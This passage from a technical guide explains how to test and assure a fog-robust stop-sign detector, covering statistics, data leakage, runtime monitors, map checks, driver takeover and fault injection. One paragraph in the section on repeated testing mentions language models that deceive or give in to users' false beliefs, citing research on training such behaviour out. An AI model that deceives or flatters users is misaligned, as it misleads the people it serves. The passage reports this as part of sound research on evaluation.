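where the four numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 and 3 new misses. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally lopsided outcome in the other direction, gives about 0.008. Statisticians call this the exact form of McNemar's test. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, so the new model is very likely better in fog. If the team had tested each model on a different set of 200 signs and got the same totals, the corresponding figure would have been about 0.03, which is weaker evidence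 from twice as many signs.

The test doesn't show that the foggy images caused the improvement, so the team still needs the control model trained on extra clear images.

The engineers should also look one by one at the signs whose results changed and the five that both models missed. Four of those five might be in fog so dense that people couldn't find them in the image either. In that case, retraining would have fixed 15 of the 16 misses it could have fixed. If branches partly hide all three newly missed signs, the new training images may contain too few such signs, and the team has a new finding to record.

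### How many signs are enough

Eight misses in 200 signs is 4%, about twice the target of 1.9%, but the true rate could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible rates, runs from 1.7% to 7.7%. If the true rate were 1.7%, only 2.5% of such tests would produce 8 or more misses, and if it were 7.7%, only 2.5% would produce 8 or fewer. The new model might just meet the target, or it might miss four times as many signs as it should. Two hundred signs are enough to show that retraining helped, but too few to tell whether the new model meets the target.

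The team therefore tests the new model on 2,000 other stop signs in fog, and it misses 80. The rate is again 4%, but the interval has narrowed to 3.2–5.0%, which is entirely above 1.9%. Retraining has removed about 60% of the misses in fog, but the target requires 81%, so retraining alone isn't enough. The team can now fill in the open evidence entry in its record with "80 of 2,000 missed; 4.0% (95% interval 3.2–5.0%); target not met". This is no reason to undo the retraining, but another measure has to deal with the remaining misses.

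If 5% of signs stand in fog, test cars have to pass about 40,000 signs to find 2,000 foggy ones, unless the drivers go out specially on foggy mornings. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many signs.

These calculations assume that every sign is a separate piece of evidence. Signs from the same drive share the same fog, camera and light, so the detector tends to find or miss them together. A rough correction is

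effective number of signs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of signs, m the number of signs per drive and ρ the correlation between results within a drive. If the 2,000 signs come from 100 drives and the correlation is 0.1, they are worth about 690 independent signs, and the interval widens to roughly 2.8–5.7%. The conclusion survives in this case, but a narrower result might not have. The same caution applies to the 18 changed signs, especially if ten of the repairs come from one foggy village.

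### When the test finds no misses

A test without a single miss doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of passing n signs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates for which this probability is below 5% are hard to reconcile with the result, so the highest plausible rate is the one at which it equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 200 signs without a miss, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1.5%.

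The rule also shows how large a test has to be. Engineers need about 158 signs without a miss to support a target of 1.9%, and 1,500 to support the overall limit of 0.2%. Werling and colleagues calculated a rate of one wrong reaction in two million for a blocked lane, which would need six million situations without a failure. Engineers therefore can't demonstrate very low rates with a test of reasonable size and have to combine several kinds of evidence.

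Good detectors will also often fail a short test that allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 1%, well within the target, would get through 158 signs without a miss only about one time in five. If the team instead tests 2,000 signs and accepts up to 25 misses, which keeps the upper end of the interval below 1.9%, the same detector passes about nine times in ten. The team mustn't discard a test because of a miss and start again until it gets a clean run, because the 3/n rule doesn't hold for a run selected this way.

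### Checking the other conditions

Suppose the old and new models each miss 20 of the 18,000 signs outside fog, but retraining has fixed five misses in full daylight and caused five new ones in half-light, where misses rise from 10 to 15 in 1,000. With only five changes in half-light, the exact test cannot give a p-value below the customary 0.05. Even when all five are in the same direction, as here, it gives 2 × (½)⁵ ≈ 0.06, which might be reported as "no significant regression". It is better to decide in advance how much worse the detector may get in half-light, then test enough signs to rule out a larger decline.

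Even a small increase in misses outside fog also lowers the target miss rate in fog. If misses outside fog had risen from 20 to 29, that target would drop from 1.9% to about 0.9%. The team also has to test the model on foggy images without a stop sign, because training on faint octagons may make it report stop signs that aren't there.

Hawkins's list of conditions covers the weather, the light and the sign, but not the state of the camera. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 factors that can degrade a camera's images, such as a scratched lens, a misaligned sensor or distortion by the windscreen. It sorts these factors into five groups and gives each factor two or three states. Combining the states within each group, and leaving out contradictory combinations, produces between 12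 and 108 situations per group, or 252 in total. Combining them across all groups would produce about 80 million. The paper reports no test results for this method and leaves selecting the most critical situations to later work.

For a detector retrained to work better in fog, it seems sensible to start by testing similar conditions. A dirty lens, low sun and dusk also lower contrast, so the new training images are most likely to have changed the results there, for better or worse. Some conditions will look worse by chance. If retraining had made no difference anywhere, the chance that at least one of 20 independent comparisons would be significant at the 5% level could be as high as 64%, so the team should repeat any suspicious comparison on new images.

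### When test images leak into training

Data leakage in machine learning means that information from the test set has reached the training set. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one car maker about leakage. All six who worked directly on data and models had come across it, at work or in earlier projects.

The most common cause of leakage was a careless split. One engineer had pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation, which puts nearly identical images from the same drive in both sets. Another engineer found images of the same place, taken while driving in opposite directions, in both sets. Leakage also occurred when a team re-split its data so often that no unseen images remained. Some engineers became suspicious because the results seemed too good.

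They recalled catching the leaks in pilot projects, long before production. This is only mildly reassuring, because they could report only the leaks that somebody noticed. A small leak that lowers the measured miss rate from 4% to 3% wouldn't look suspicious.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measures how much leakage can inflate test scores. It examines programs that map the nearby road from a car's sensor data, and two public datasets used to train and test them. In one of these datasets, nuScenes, about 80% of validation samples and 85% of test samples were recorded less than five metres from a training sample, so the programs could score well by memorizing locations. With the training and test data separated by location, some programs lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, and several earlier conclusions about which designs worked best no longer held.

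Both datasets keep images from the same drive together, which is a fair precaution for moving objects such as cars. But stop signs, like road edges, don't move. If the training data include a particular junction, the detector may recognise the sign there from the house behind it, even on another day and in fog. The team should therefore separate its data by place as well as by drive.

Leakage is particularly misleading in a comparison between an old and a new model. If the new training images come from the same foggy drives as the test images, only the new model was trained on those scenes. The leak then improves only the new model's result, which makes the measure look more effective than it is.

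The engineers interviewed suggested splitting the data by simple rules of time and place, using GPS positions where available. They also use a pre-trained network to convert images into lists of numbers, which they compare to keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. One recommended a fixed evaluation set from entirely different locations.

### Using the same test too often

A test set can also lose its value without any leak. Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the detector, all with a true miss rate of 4%, and test each on the same 200 foggy signs. Each version has about a 4% chance of missing three signs or fewer, which would give a measured miss rate of at most 1.5% and appear to meet the target of 1.9%. If the results vary independently, there is about a 55% chance that at least one version appears to meet the target, although none does. In practice, versions tested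 on the same signs produce related results, so the effect would be smaller but wouldn't disappear.

The 200 signs in the worked example are also a less fair test because the engineers studied the 20 missed signs to find the cause, and may have chosen the new training images with those signs in mind. The 2,000 new signs provide a fairer test as well as a narrower interval.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) faced the problem of repeated testing on a larger scale. AI agents tried to train ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief, out of language models. The agents tested roughly 150 training methods per behaviour on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of so many noisy scores is biased upwards, so they kept another benchmark out of the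 agents' reach. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as the final test of that choice. For that they used simulated conversations that had played no part in the selection. They also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements held in almost every case. The check for side effects was less strict. A method failed only if the new model's 95% interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the old model's. By that standard, even the fall from 20 to 8 misses in fog wouldn't count as a change, because the two intervals overlap.

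### What a haze level of 0.5 means

Because real fog is hard to schedule, Hawkins tests the chosen detector with artificial haze. The method comes from *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which uses a simpler version of the fog formula given earlier. It mixes the same share ε of haze colour into every pixel, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single flat colour. Paterson and colleagues call ε a "proxy" for the density of the haze. The detector keeps the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to ε = 0.5.

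It is possible to translate the level into visibility for the sign itself. In the earlier formula, a sign at distance d keeps a share e^(−βd) of its contrast, so half the contrast is gone when β × d is about 0.69. Since β is roughly 3 divided by the visibility, this happens when the visibility is about 4.3 times the distance to the sign:

| Distance to the sign | Visibility at which the haze level is 0.5 |
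|---|---|
| 25 metres | about 110 metres |
| 54 metres | about 230 metres |
| 80 metres | about 350 metres |

For a sign at the 80 metres in Hawkins's requirement, the result covers only fog with a visibility of 350 metres or more. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour on a wet road has to detect the sign from 54 metres away, which corresponds to a haze level of about 0.8 when visibility is 100 metres. Before running the test, a team should work out which haze levels it needs to cover, based on the speeds and fog its own cars will encounter. Hawkins also wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he gives no human results for comparison.

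There is also some doubt about which model the result describes. Hawkins calls the chosen model 3b. In *DeepCert*, 3B is one of six networks that classify small cropped images of seven speed-limit signs, a much easier task than finding a stop sign in a street scene. If Hawkins took the curve from *DeepCert*, it illustrates the method but isn't evidence about stop signs.

In the *DeepCert* experiments, the network that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, was no longer the most accurate above a haze level of about 0.7, so a ranking in clear weather may not hold in fog. One type of sign seemed almost immune to haze only because the networks classified a blank image as that type. Similarly, a detector that reports a stop sign whenever visibility is very poor would have a very low miss rate in fog, which is another reason to count false reports.

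A network that passes at one haze level may fail at a lower one that nobody tested. Paterson and colleagues can rule this out for individual images with a mathematical proof, but the proof works only for certain kinds of networks and takes much longer than a test.

### Artificial fog and real fog

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, directly compared how a range of models perform in artificial and real bad weather. The models label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, and all were trained on the same clear-weather images. The researchers tested each model on images with 15 kinds of artificial disturbance and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

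If artificial disturbances are a good substitute, models that do well on them should also do well in the real conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none:

| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

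Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the high average that developers don't need to photograph real bad weather, but their own figures for fog contradict this. A correlation of 0.349 means that results in artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Artificial frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the image, predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did.

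*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) offers some evidence for artificial tests. The researchers collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and found that every technique that helped against artificial disturbances also helped with these. But blur is easier to imitate than fog, because the effect of fog depends on the distance to each object. A fog simulation that uses distances may well do better than the one Agnihotri and colleagues tested. Stop-sign detectors may also behave differently from models that label pixels.

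Even a correlation of 1 would show only that the models come out in the same order in artificial fog as on the road. The miss rates themselves could still differ. The team has good reason to worry if a detector fails in light artificial haze. A pass shows only that the detector tolerates one particular loss of contrast, so the team still has to measure its miss rate in real fog. This is why the 2,000 signs in the worked example have to come from real drives.

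The test is even weaker if the developers used the same formula to produce the training images. In Hawkins's example, both the training data and the verification data contain artificial images. A detector trained and tested on the same kind of artificial fog may have learned to handle the fog that the formula produces but not real fog. Testing with a different fog model would reduce this risk but not remove it.

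Artificial fog is still very useful for comparisons. Engineers can apply ten levels of haze to the same thousand signs overnight and find the conditions in which a new model is worse than the old one. They can then look for those conditions in real fog. To judge how far to trust the simulation, they can run several versions of their own detector in both kinds of fog and check whether the versions rank in the same order.

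### Defences that failed a harder test

The defences against manipulated images that failed soon after publication had done well in their developers' own tests. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) attribute such failures in large part to the difficulty of testing a defence.

The accepted remedy was the adaptive attack, in which testers study how a defence works and design an attack against it. But developers who attack their own defence may not try hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all, although the developers of each had already tried an adaptive attack. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that this kind of test can't be automated.

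*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that a more recent defence also offered very little protection. The paper warns that attacks can contain bugs, so an attack may fail because it is faulty rather than because the defence works.

Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that each attack has run to completion. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 images per model, but still describes robustness to attacks as often measured improperly. A fixed package makes results comparable and prevents the most careless mistakes. But if Tramèr and colleagues are right that adaptive attacks can't be automated, passing AutoAttack is only a minimum requirement.

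Confidence intervals are of limited help here. If a model withstood AutoAttack on all 1,024 images, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate at no more than about 0.3%, but only against the four attacks that AutoAttack combines. The bound doesn't cover a new attack, because attackers choose their methods deliberately rather than at random. A team that relies on a defence against manipulated stop signs should therefore give the finished model, with full details of how the defence works, to people who didn't build it and ask them to break it.

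## Testing measures that act during operation

The retrained detector still misses 4% of stop signs in fog, about twice the target of 1.9%. Another measure has to make up for the remaining misses while the car is driving. There are four main kinds:

| Measure | What goes in | What it decides | How fast it must act | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The camera image, the detector's output, or values from inside the network | Whether to trust the output | Within a few frames | It accepts a wrong output, or rejects too many correct ones |
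| Redundant sensor or check | A second source, such as radar, LiDAR or a map | Whether the sources agree, and which one to follow | Before the car reaches its stopping distance | Both sources miss the same object |
| Automatic limit | Visibility, position, weather reports | The permitted speed or area | Before the car is deep in the fog | It reacts too late or overestimates the visibility |
| Human takeover | A warning, or what the driver sees | Whether to brake or steer | Within a few seconds | The driver isn't looking, or gets no warning |

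Four figures describe how well any of these measures works:

- Diagnostic coverage = errors caught ÷ all errors that the detector makes.
- False alarm rate = alarms on correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs.
- Delay is the time from the error to the moment when the car begins to react.
- Availability is the share of time in which the system can do its job.

Coverage is of little use without the other three figures. A monitor that rejects every image has 100% coverage, but it also prevents the car from driving at all. Delay can also make an accurate measure useless. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour in fog had about a quarter of a second to spare after the detector found the sign. A check that compares ten frames at 30 frames per second would be too slow, because it takes a third of a second.

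### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector produces 100,000 outputs and 0.1% of them are wrong (invented figures). A monitor with a coverage of 90% catches 90 of the 100 errors. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also raises 999 alarms on the 99,900 correct outputs. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. With an error rate e, a coverage c and a false alarm rate f,

share of alarms that are real = e × c ÷ (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

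Better coverage would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 errors, only 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Using the monitor where errors are common would also raise the share of real alarms. In fog, where the detector misses 4% of signs, about 79% of the monitor's alarms would be real.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the car reacts to them. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three reactions. The car can stop (fail-safe), switch to a backup system (fail-operational), or carry on more cautiously, for example at a lower speed (fail-degraded). At 30 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 1% per frame means 18 false alarms a minute. Passengers might not notice if the car briefly eased off the accelerator each time, but it couldn't make 18 emergency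 stops a minute.

### Monitors and unfamiliar images

Many monitors look for unfamiliar images, on the assumption that a network works well on images like those it learned from and badly on others. Engineers can easily test such a monitor by mixing familiar and unfamiliar images and counting how many it sorts correctly. This test doesn't check whether the network was right, and a network can make mistakes on familiar images and work well on unfamiliar ones.

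Guérin, Delmas and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They used two image-classification networks and 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images showed unknown kinds of object, had changes such as blur or extra brightness, or contained deliberate attacks. They then simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one.

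Even this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases on unknown objects, where it did best, and it did worse on changed images and attacks. It also rejected many correct outputs. In one example, a network classified 94% of the original images correctly and 80% after the researchers brightened them. A monitor that rejects all the brightened images as unfamiliar therefore rejects a correct output four times out of five. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they scored the monitors on detecting actual errors instead of unfamiliar images.

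A more recent experiment shows how large this drawback can be. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the 2022 study, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for a normal landing. The second compares the image's brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail with those of the training images. The third compares values inside the network with the values that accompanied correct detections in training.

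The network got about 20% of the 2,212 computer-generated test images wrong, under a strict standard for the position of the box. All three monitors together rejected about half of these, but they also rejected 31% of all images although the network had been right. Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images. Converted into coverage and false alarm rate, they look like this:

| Images | Monitor | Coverage | False alarm rate |
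|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Position | 23% | 20% |
| Normal | Appearance | 20% | 19% |
| Normal | Inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| Normal | All three | 48% | 39% |
| Light artificial fog | Appearance | 37% | 41% |
| Light artificial fog | Inside the network | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy artificial fog | Appearance | 96% | 94% |
| Heavy artificial fog | Inside the network | 27% | 13% |

In heavy fog, the appearance monitor had a coverage of 96%, but it also rejected 94% of the images that the network got right, so it was detecting the fog rather than the errors. In light fog, it rejected correct outputs slightly more often than wrong ones. The three monitors together rejected 41% of normal images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the monitor inside the network clearly distinguished wrong outputs from right ones, and it missed most of the errors.

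The comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to enforce the limits of operation whether or not the network performs well. Dario and colleagues also argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare conditions such as fog. That may be true for an airline, but a taxi service in a foggy river valley would lose much of its business. They agree that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

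### A monitor that checks a rule

Engineers can state how a correct output should behave over time and monitor for violations, instead of judging images. Yang and Wang required confidence to be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres in front of the car. They tested this rule in a driving simulator on 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

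The detector failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor flagged 29 of them (94% coverage). In one of these scenarios, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output for 12 frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% of drives.

These results overstate how well the monitor works, because the researchers counted a failure whenever the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The monitor missed two failures in which the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule about pedestrians didn't apply. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can supply each object's true identity to check this rule,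 but a car on the road would need another sensor to determine it.

The same gap makes this kind of monitor a poor choice for signs that the detector misses in fog. Like a tracker, it helps only when the detector finds a sign and then loses it.

### Second sensors and the map check

A second source of data can reveal an object that the detector missed. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) compare the outputs of different parts of a self-driving system, such as the obstacles found by its camera and by its LiDAR. Their checks typically took less than five milliseconds, and in realistic simulations they caught problems early enough for the car to stop before an accident.

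When two sources disagree, one of them is wrong, but the car can't always identify which one. Antonante and colleagues show that the number of faults a system can identify depends on how much redundancy it has. For stop signs, the safer policy is to stop if either source reports one, even if the car sometimes stops where workers have removed the sign.

To test the map check, the engineers replay the drives past the 2,000 foggy stop signs with the map switched on. They need a list of the real signs that doesn't come from the map, because otherwise a sign that is missing from the map and that the detector fails to detect would never count as missed. Annotators can't rely on the foggy images to make this list either, so someone should drive the route again in clear weather, before any signs change.

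Suppose the map contains 56 of the 80 signs that the detector missed (all counts in this example are invented). The map then covers 70% of the detector's misses, and 24 of the 2,000 signs are missing from both sources. That is 1.2%, with an upper limit of about 1.8% at 95% confidence, just below the target of 1.9%.

The margin is small. If the signs come from 100 drives and results within a drive are correlated as in the previous section, the upper limit rises to about 2.3%. The coverage is even less certain, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 80%, because it is estimated from 80 misses, regardless of how many signs the cars passed. A better detector makes fewer errors, so it takes more driving to collect enough of them to test the map.

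### Signs that no map contains

The 24 remaining misses need a closer look. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 signs were temporary ones at roadworks:

| Type of sign | Signs | Missed by the detector | Missed by both | Share missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1,940 | 68 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Temporary | 60 | 12 | 12 | 20% |
| All | 2,000 | 80 | 24 | 1.2% |

The map catches 82% of the misses at permanent signs and none at temporary ones. In fog, the car misses one temporary sign in five, at places where people may be working on the road, which cannot be seen from the overall rate of 1.2%. The overall rate would also rise with the number of roadworks. If 7% of signs were temporary instead of 3%, it would be about 2%, above the target.

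A better map wouldn't solve this on the day that workers put up a new sign. A car that finds a temporary sign in clear weather could report it to the rest of the fleet, but somebody would have to remove the entry when the roadworks end. The car could also slow down in fog whenever it detects cones or barriers, or when the road authority has announced roadworks. Sixty signs are too few for a reliable estimate, so the engineers should put up temporary signs on a test track and wait for fog.

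### Automatic limits on speed and area

A car with a speed limit for fog measures visibility and slows down before it reaches a sign, so the limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a particular error. Engineers can test the limit by driving with an independent visibility meter and comparing the car's speed with the speed the rule permits.

Tests need to examine transitions as well as averages, because the transition is the dangerous moment. If a car enters a fog bank at 50 kilometres per hour and takes five seconds to detect the fog, it travels 69 metres before it begins to slow. The fog speed limit therefore doesn't help it stop at a sign 40 metres into the fog. Tests should include sudden fog, patchy fog, and a dirty visibility sensor. Area limits need similar tests at the boundary, including what the car does when its estimated position is wrong by a few metres.

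A limit can also be too cautious. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit people. The robot can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle and stop for anything too close. But a car that stopped for every object its laser detected would hardly be usable, because in traffic there is always something nearby.

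One way to limit the loss is to slow the car only when its uncertainty is dangerous. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tried this with simulated cruise controls that use a camera to follow a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. The camera's estimates get worse in rain and fog. A second network works out which actual situations could have produced the estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. For example, if the car ahead could be 20 or 30 metres away, the controller assumes 20.

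The corrected system stayed safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios (73%) in which the original system had become unsafe, and trips took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that in the other 12, the true situation may not have been among those that the second network identified as possible. Because the original had failed in all 45 scenarios, this result doesn't show whether the correction ever causes problems in scenarios that were safe before.

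For stop signs, the same idea would mean that the car treats every junction in fog as if it had a stop sign. This would also work for temporary signs, provided the car recognises the junction, but the car would make many unnecessary stops.

### How reliably people take over

Engineers may want to count a driver, if there is one, as a safety measure. Most of the evidence concerns how quickly people respond to a warning. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. If the manufacturers' cases came from professional test drivers, who expect to intervene, they are a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners respond.

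Fog doesn't seem to slow drivers' reactions. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), 30 people in a driving simulator took 3.12 seconds on average to react, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds, and visibility had no significant effect. But fog leaves drivers less distance to stop. At 50 kilometres per hour on a wet road, a driver who reacts in 3.12 seconds needs about 83 metres to stop. One who takes 4.4 seconds, about two standard deviations above the mean, needs 101 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, the car has to warn the slower driver before the sign comes into view.

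Real cars sometimes give drivers much less time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests of two vehicles in situations that their steering systems couldn't handle. The vehicles signaled the driver to take over about half a second before leaving the lane, less than a fifth of the average reaction time.

A missed stop sign is worse still, because the car doesn't detect its error and so gives no warning. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Liu and He (2026) studied such silent failures with 48 people in a simulator. Displays projected into the driver's view improved takeovers, apparently by making drivers more aware of the situation. Simulator results may be optimistic, though, if participants expect a failure. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for instance, the researchers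 told participants beforehand that the automation might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene.

Ordinary drivers don't always respond, even to a clear warning. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (2026) describes confidential Ford documents from 2018–19, when the company was developing its hands-free system BlueCruise. In Ford's research, some drivers let their attention drift from the road or didn't react when the system told them to take over. Ford says it improved the displays and messages before release, and that the system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention.

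Average reaction times leave out drivers who never react. For a safety calculation, engineers need the share of errors that drivers correct in time, with and without a warning. They should measure this with drivers who have used the system long enough to trust it.

### When the safeguards fail together

Two fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 show that several safeguards can fail at once. In both, a Ford drove into stationary vehicles on a motorway at night, and neither the system nor the driver braked or steered. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* (2026) reports that in the Texas crash, BlueCruise didn't detect the stopped car and the automatic emergency braking didn't respond to it. The driver had received two alerts to watch the road 30 seconds before the crash.

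The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found that the system for detecting distracted drivers had missed glances away from the road, as Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The car had a detector, emergency braking, a driver and a monitor for the driver, but their failures were connected, since the NTSB concluded that drivers relied too much on the automation. A Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. If so, this was a functional insufficiency rather than a fault.

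A monitor can also become less effective in the same conditions that make the model fail. In the runway experiment, heavy image noise made the network wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor inside it caught only 6% of those errors, compared with 20% on normal images. Dario and colleagues explain that this kind of monitor is affected by whatever disturbs the network. Fog may affect monitors in cars in a similar way. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, mentions a US investigation that began after crashes in which Tesla's system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility.

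To measure how often failures coincide, engineers have to run the model and the safeguard on the same inputs and count the cases in which both fail, as with the 24 signs in the map test. They should also list what the model and the safeguard share, such as a camera, a power supply, a training set, or the assumption that somebody is watching.

### Injecting errors on purpose

A good detector rarely makes errors, so waiting for enough errors to test the rest of the car would take too long. Engineers instead insert errors on purpose, a method called fault injection, and check whether the car stays safe.

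Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, injected errors into simulations of an automated car that has to cross a one-way street. The car looks for a gap between five other cars, which have right of way and approach at up to 54 kilometres per hour. The researchers altered the list of objects that the decision software received, without changing the camera or the detector. They tested 200 combinations of error type, settings, probability and persistence, and ran 9,661 simulations with error injection and 8,695 without.

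Without injection, about 1% of runs ended in a collision. With it, the odds were 3.09 times as high:

| Injected error | What the decision software receives | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car is absent | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All cars in a sector of 40 to 60 degrees are absent | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Positions are rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
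| Phantom | A car appears that doesn't exist | 2.23 |
| Delay | Positions are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | Distances are wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not significant) |

The detailed results are useful for setting requirements. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision, while 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, so the permissible delay in this scenario probably lies between the two. Injected errors that hid the first car or put a phantom in its place made the odds six times as high, while errors involving the third car reduced them to a quarter. The danger of an error therefore depends on the situation, so an average over all missed cars can be misleading.

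The ratios probably understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs. For half the combinations, the software decided once at the start of each run whether to insert the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about 82% of those runs contained no error.

This also casts doubt on the reported change in distance between the cars. Nascimento and colleagues report that the smallest distance averaged 8.62 metres without injection and fell by 1.73 metres in those runs. But if only 18% of the runs contained an error, the average would have fallen by only 1.57 metres even if every error had reduced the distance to zero. Switching on the injection software must have changed something else in the simulation. The collision results are more believable because collisions became steadily more common as the probability of an error rose from 1% to 50%, though they come from one junction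 and a deliberately simple controller.

The experiment tested how a car responds to false information, not whether a monitor would have caught it. Where engineers insert the error determines what they test. To test the stop-sign car's response, they can delete a sign from the database of surrounding objects for one frame, ten frames, or the whole approach, and see how long a gap the car tolerates. To test the map check, they have to delete the detector's report but leave the map's entry in place. To find failures that affect the detector and its monitor together, they have to add the fog to the camera image before either processes it.

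## Judging whether the measures together are enough

Retraining reduced the stop-sign detector's misses in fog from 10% to 4%, and the map check reduced them to 1.2%. Outside fog, the detector still misses 0.11% of stop signs (all invented figures). Before the manufacturer lets its cars drive in the river valley, somebody has to explain why these results together mean that the cars will stay within the overall limit of 0.2%. Somebody else should then try to find a flaw in the explanation.

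### The parts of an assurance argument

This explanation is the assurance argument. Under the definition in the standard ISO/IEC 15026, as quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), it has to include the "explicit assumptions" behind the claim as well as the evidence. For the stop signs it could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
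| Claim | In the river valley, the car fails to register at most 0.2% of the stop signs on its path in time to brake |
| Evidence | With the map on, 24 of 2,000 signs in fog were missed; without it, 20 of 18,000 signs outside fog |
| Assumptions | 5% of the signs stand in fog; the list of real signs used in the tests is complete; the released cars have the same camera, model and map as the test cars |
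| Step from evidence to claim | The overall miss rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each condition occurs |

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for claims and evidence and lines between them. The diagram makes a long argument easier to follow, but a line only shows that somebody thinks one box supports another.

The assumptions deserve as much attention as the test results. In Hawkins's example, the developers collected their images with a different camera from the one in the car. They justify this on the grounds that the cameras perform comparably and produce images of the same resolution. That may be good enough on a clear day, but equal resolution doesn't show that both cameras retain the same contrast in fog. The images also come from Germany, although the car is meant for British roads. The developers removed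 the signs that don't apply in Britain, but the images would still be missing any British signs that Germany lacks.

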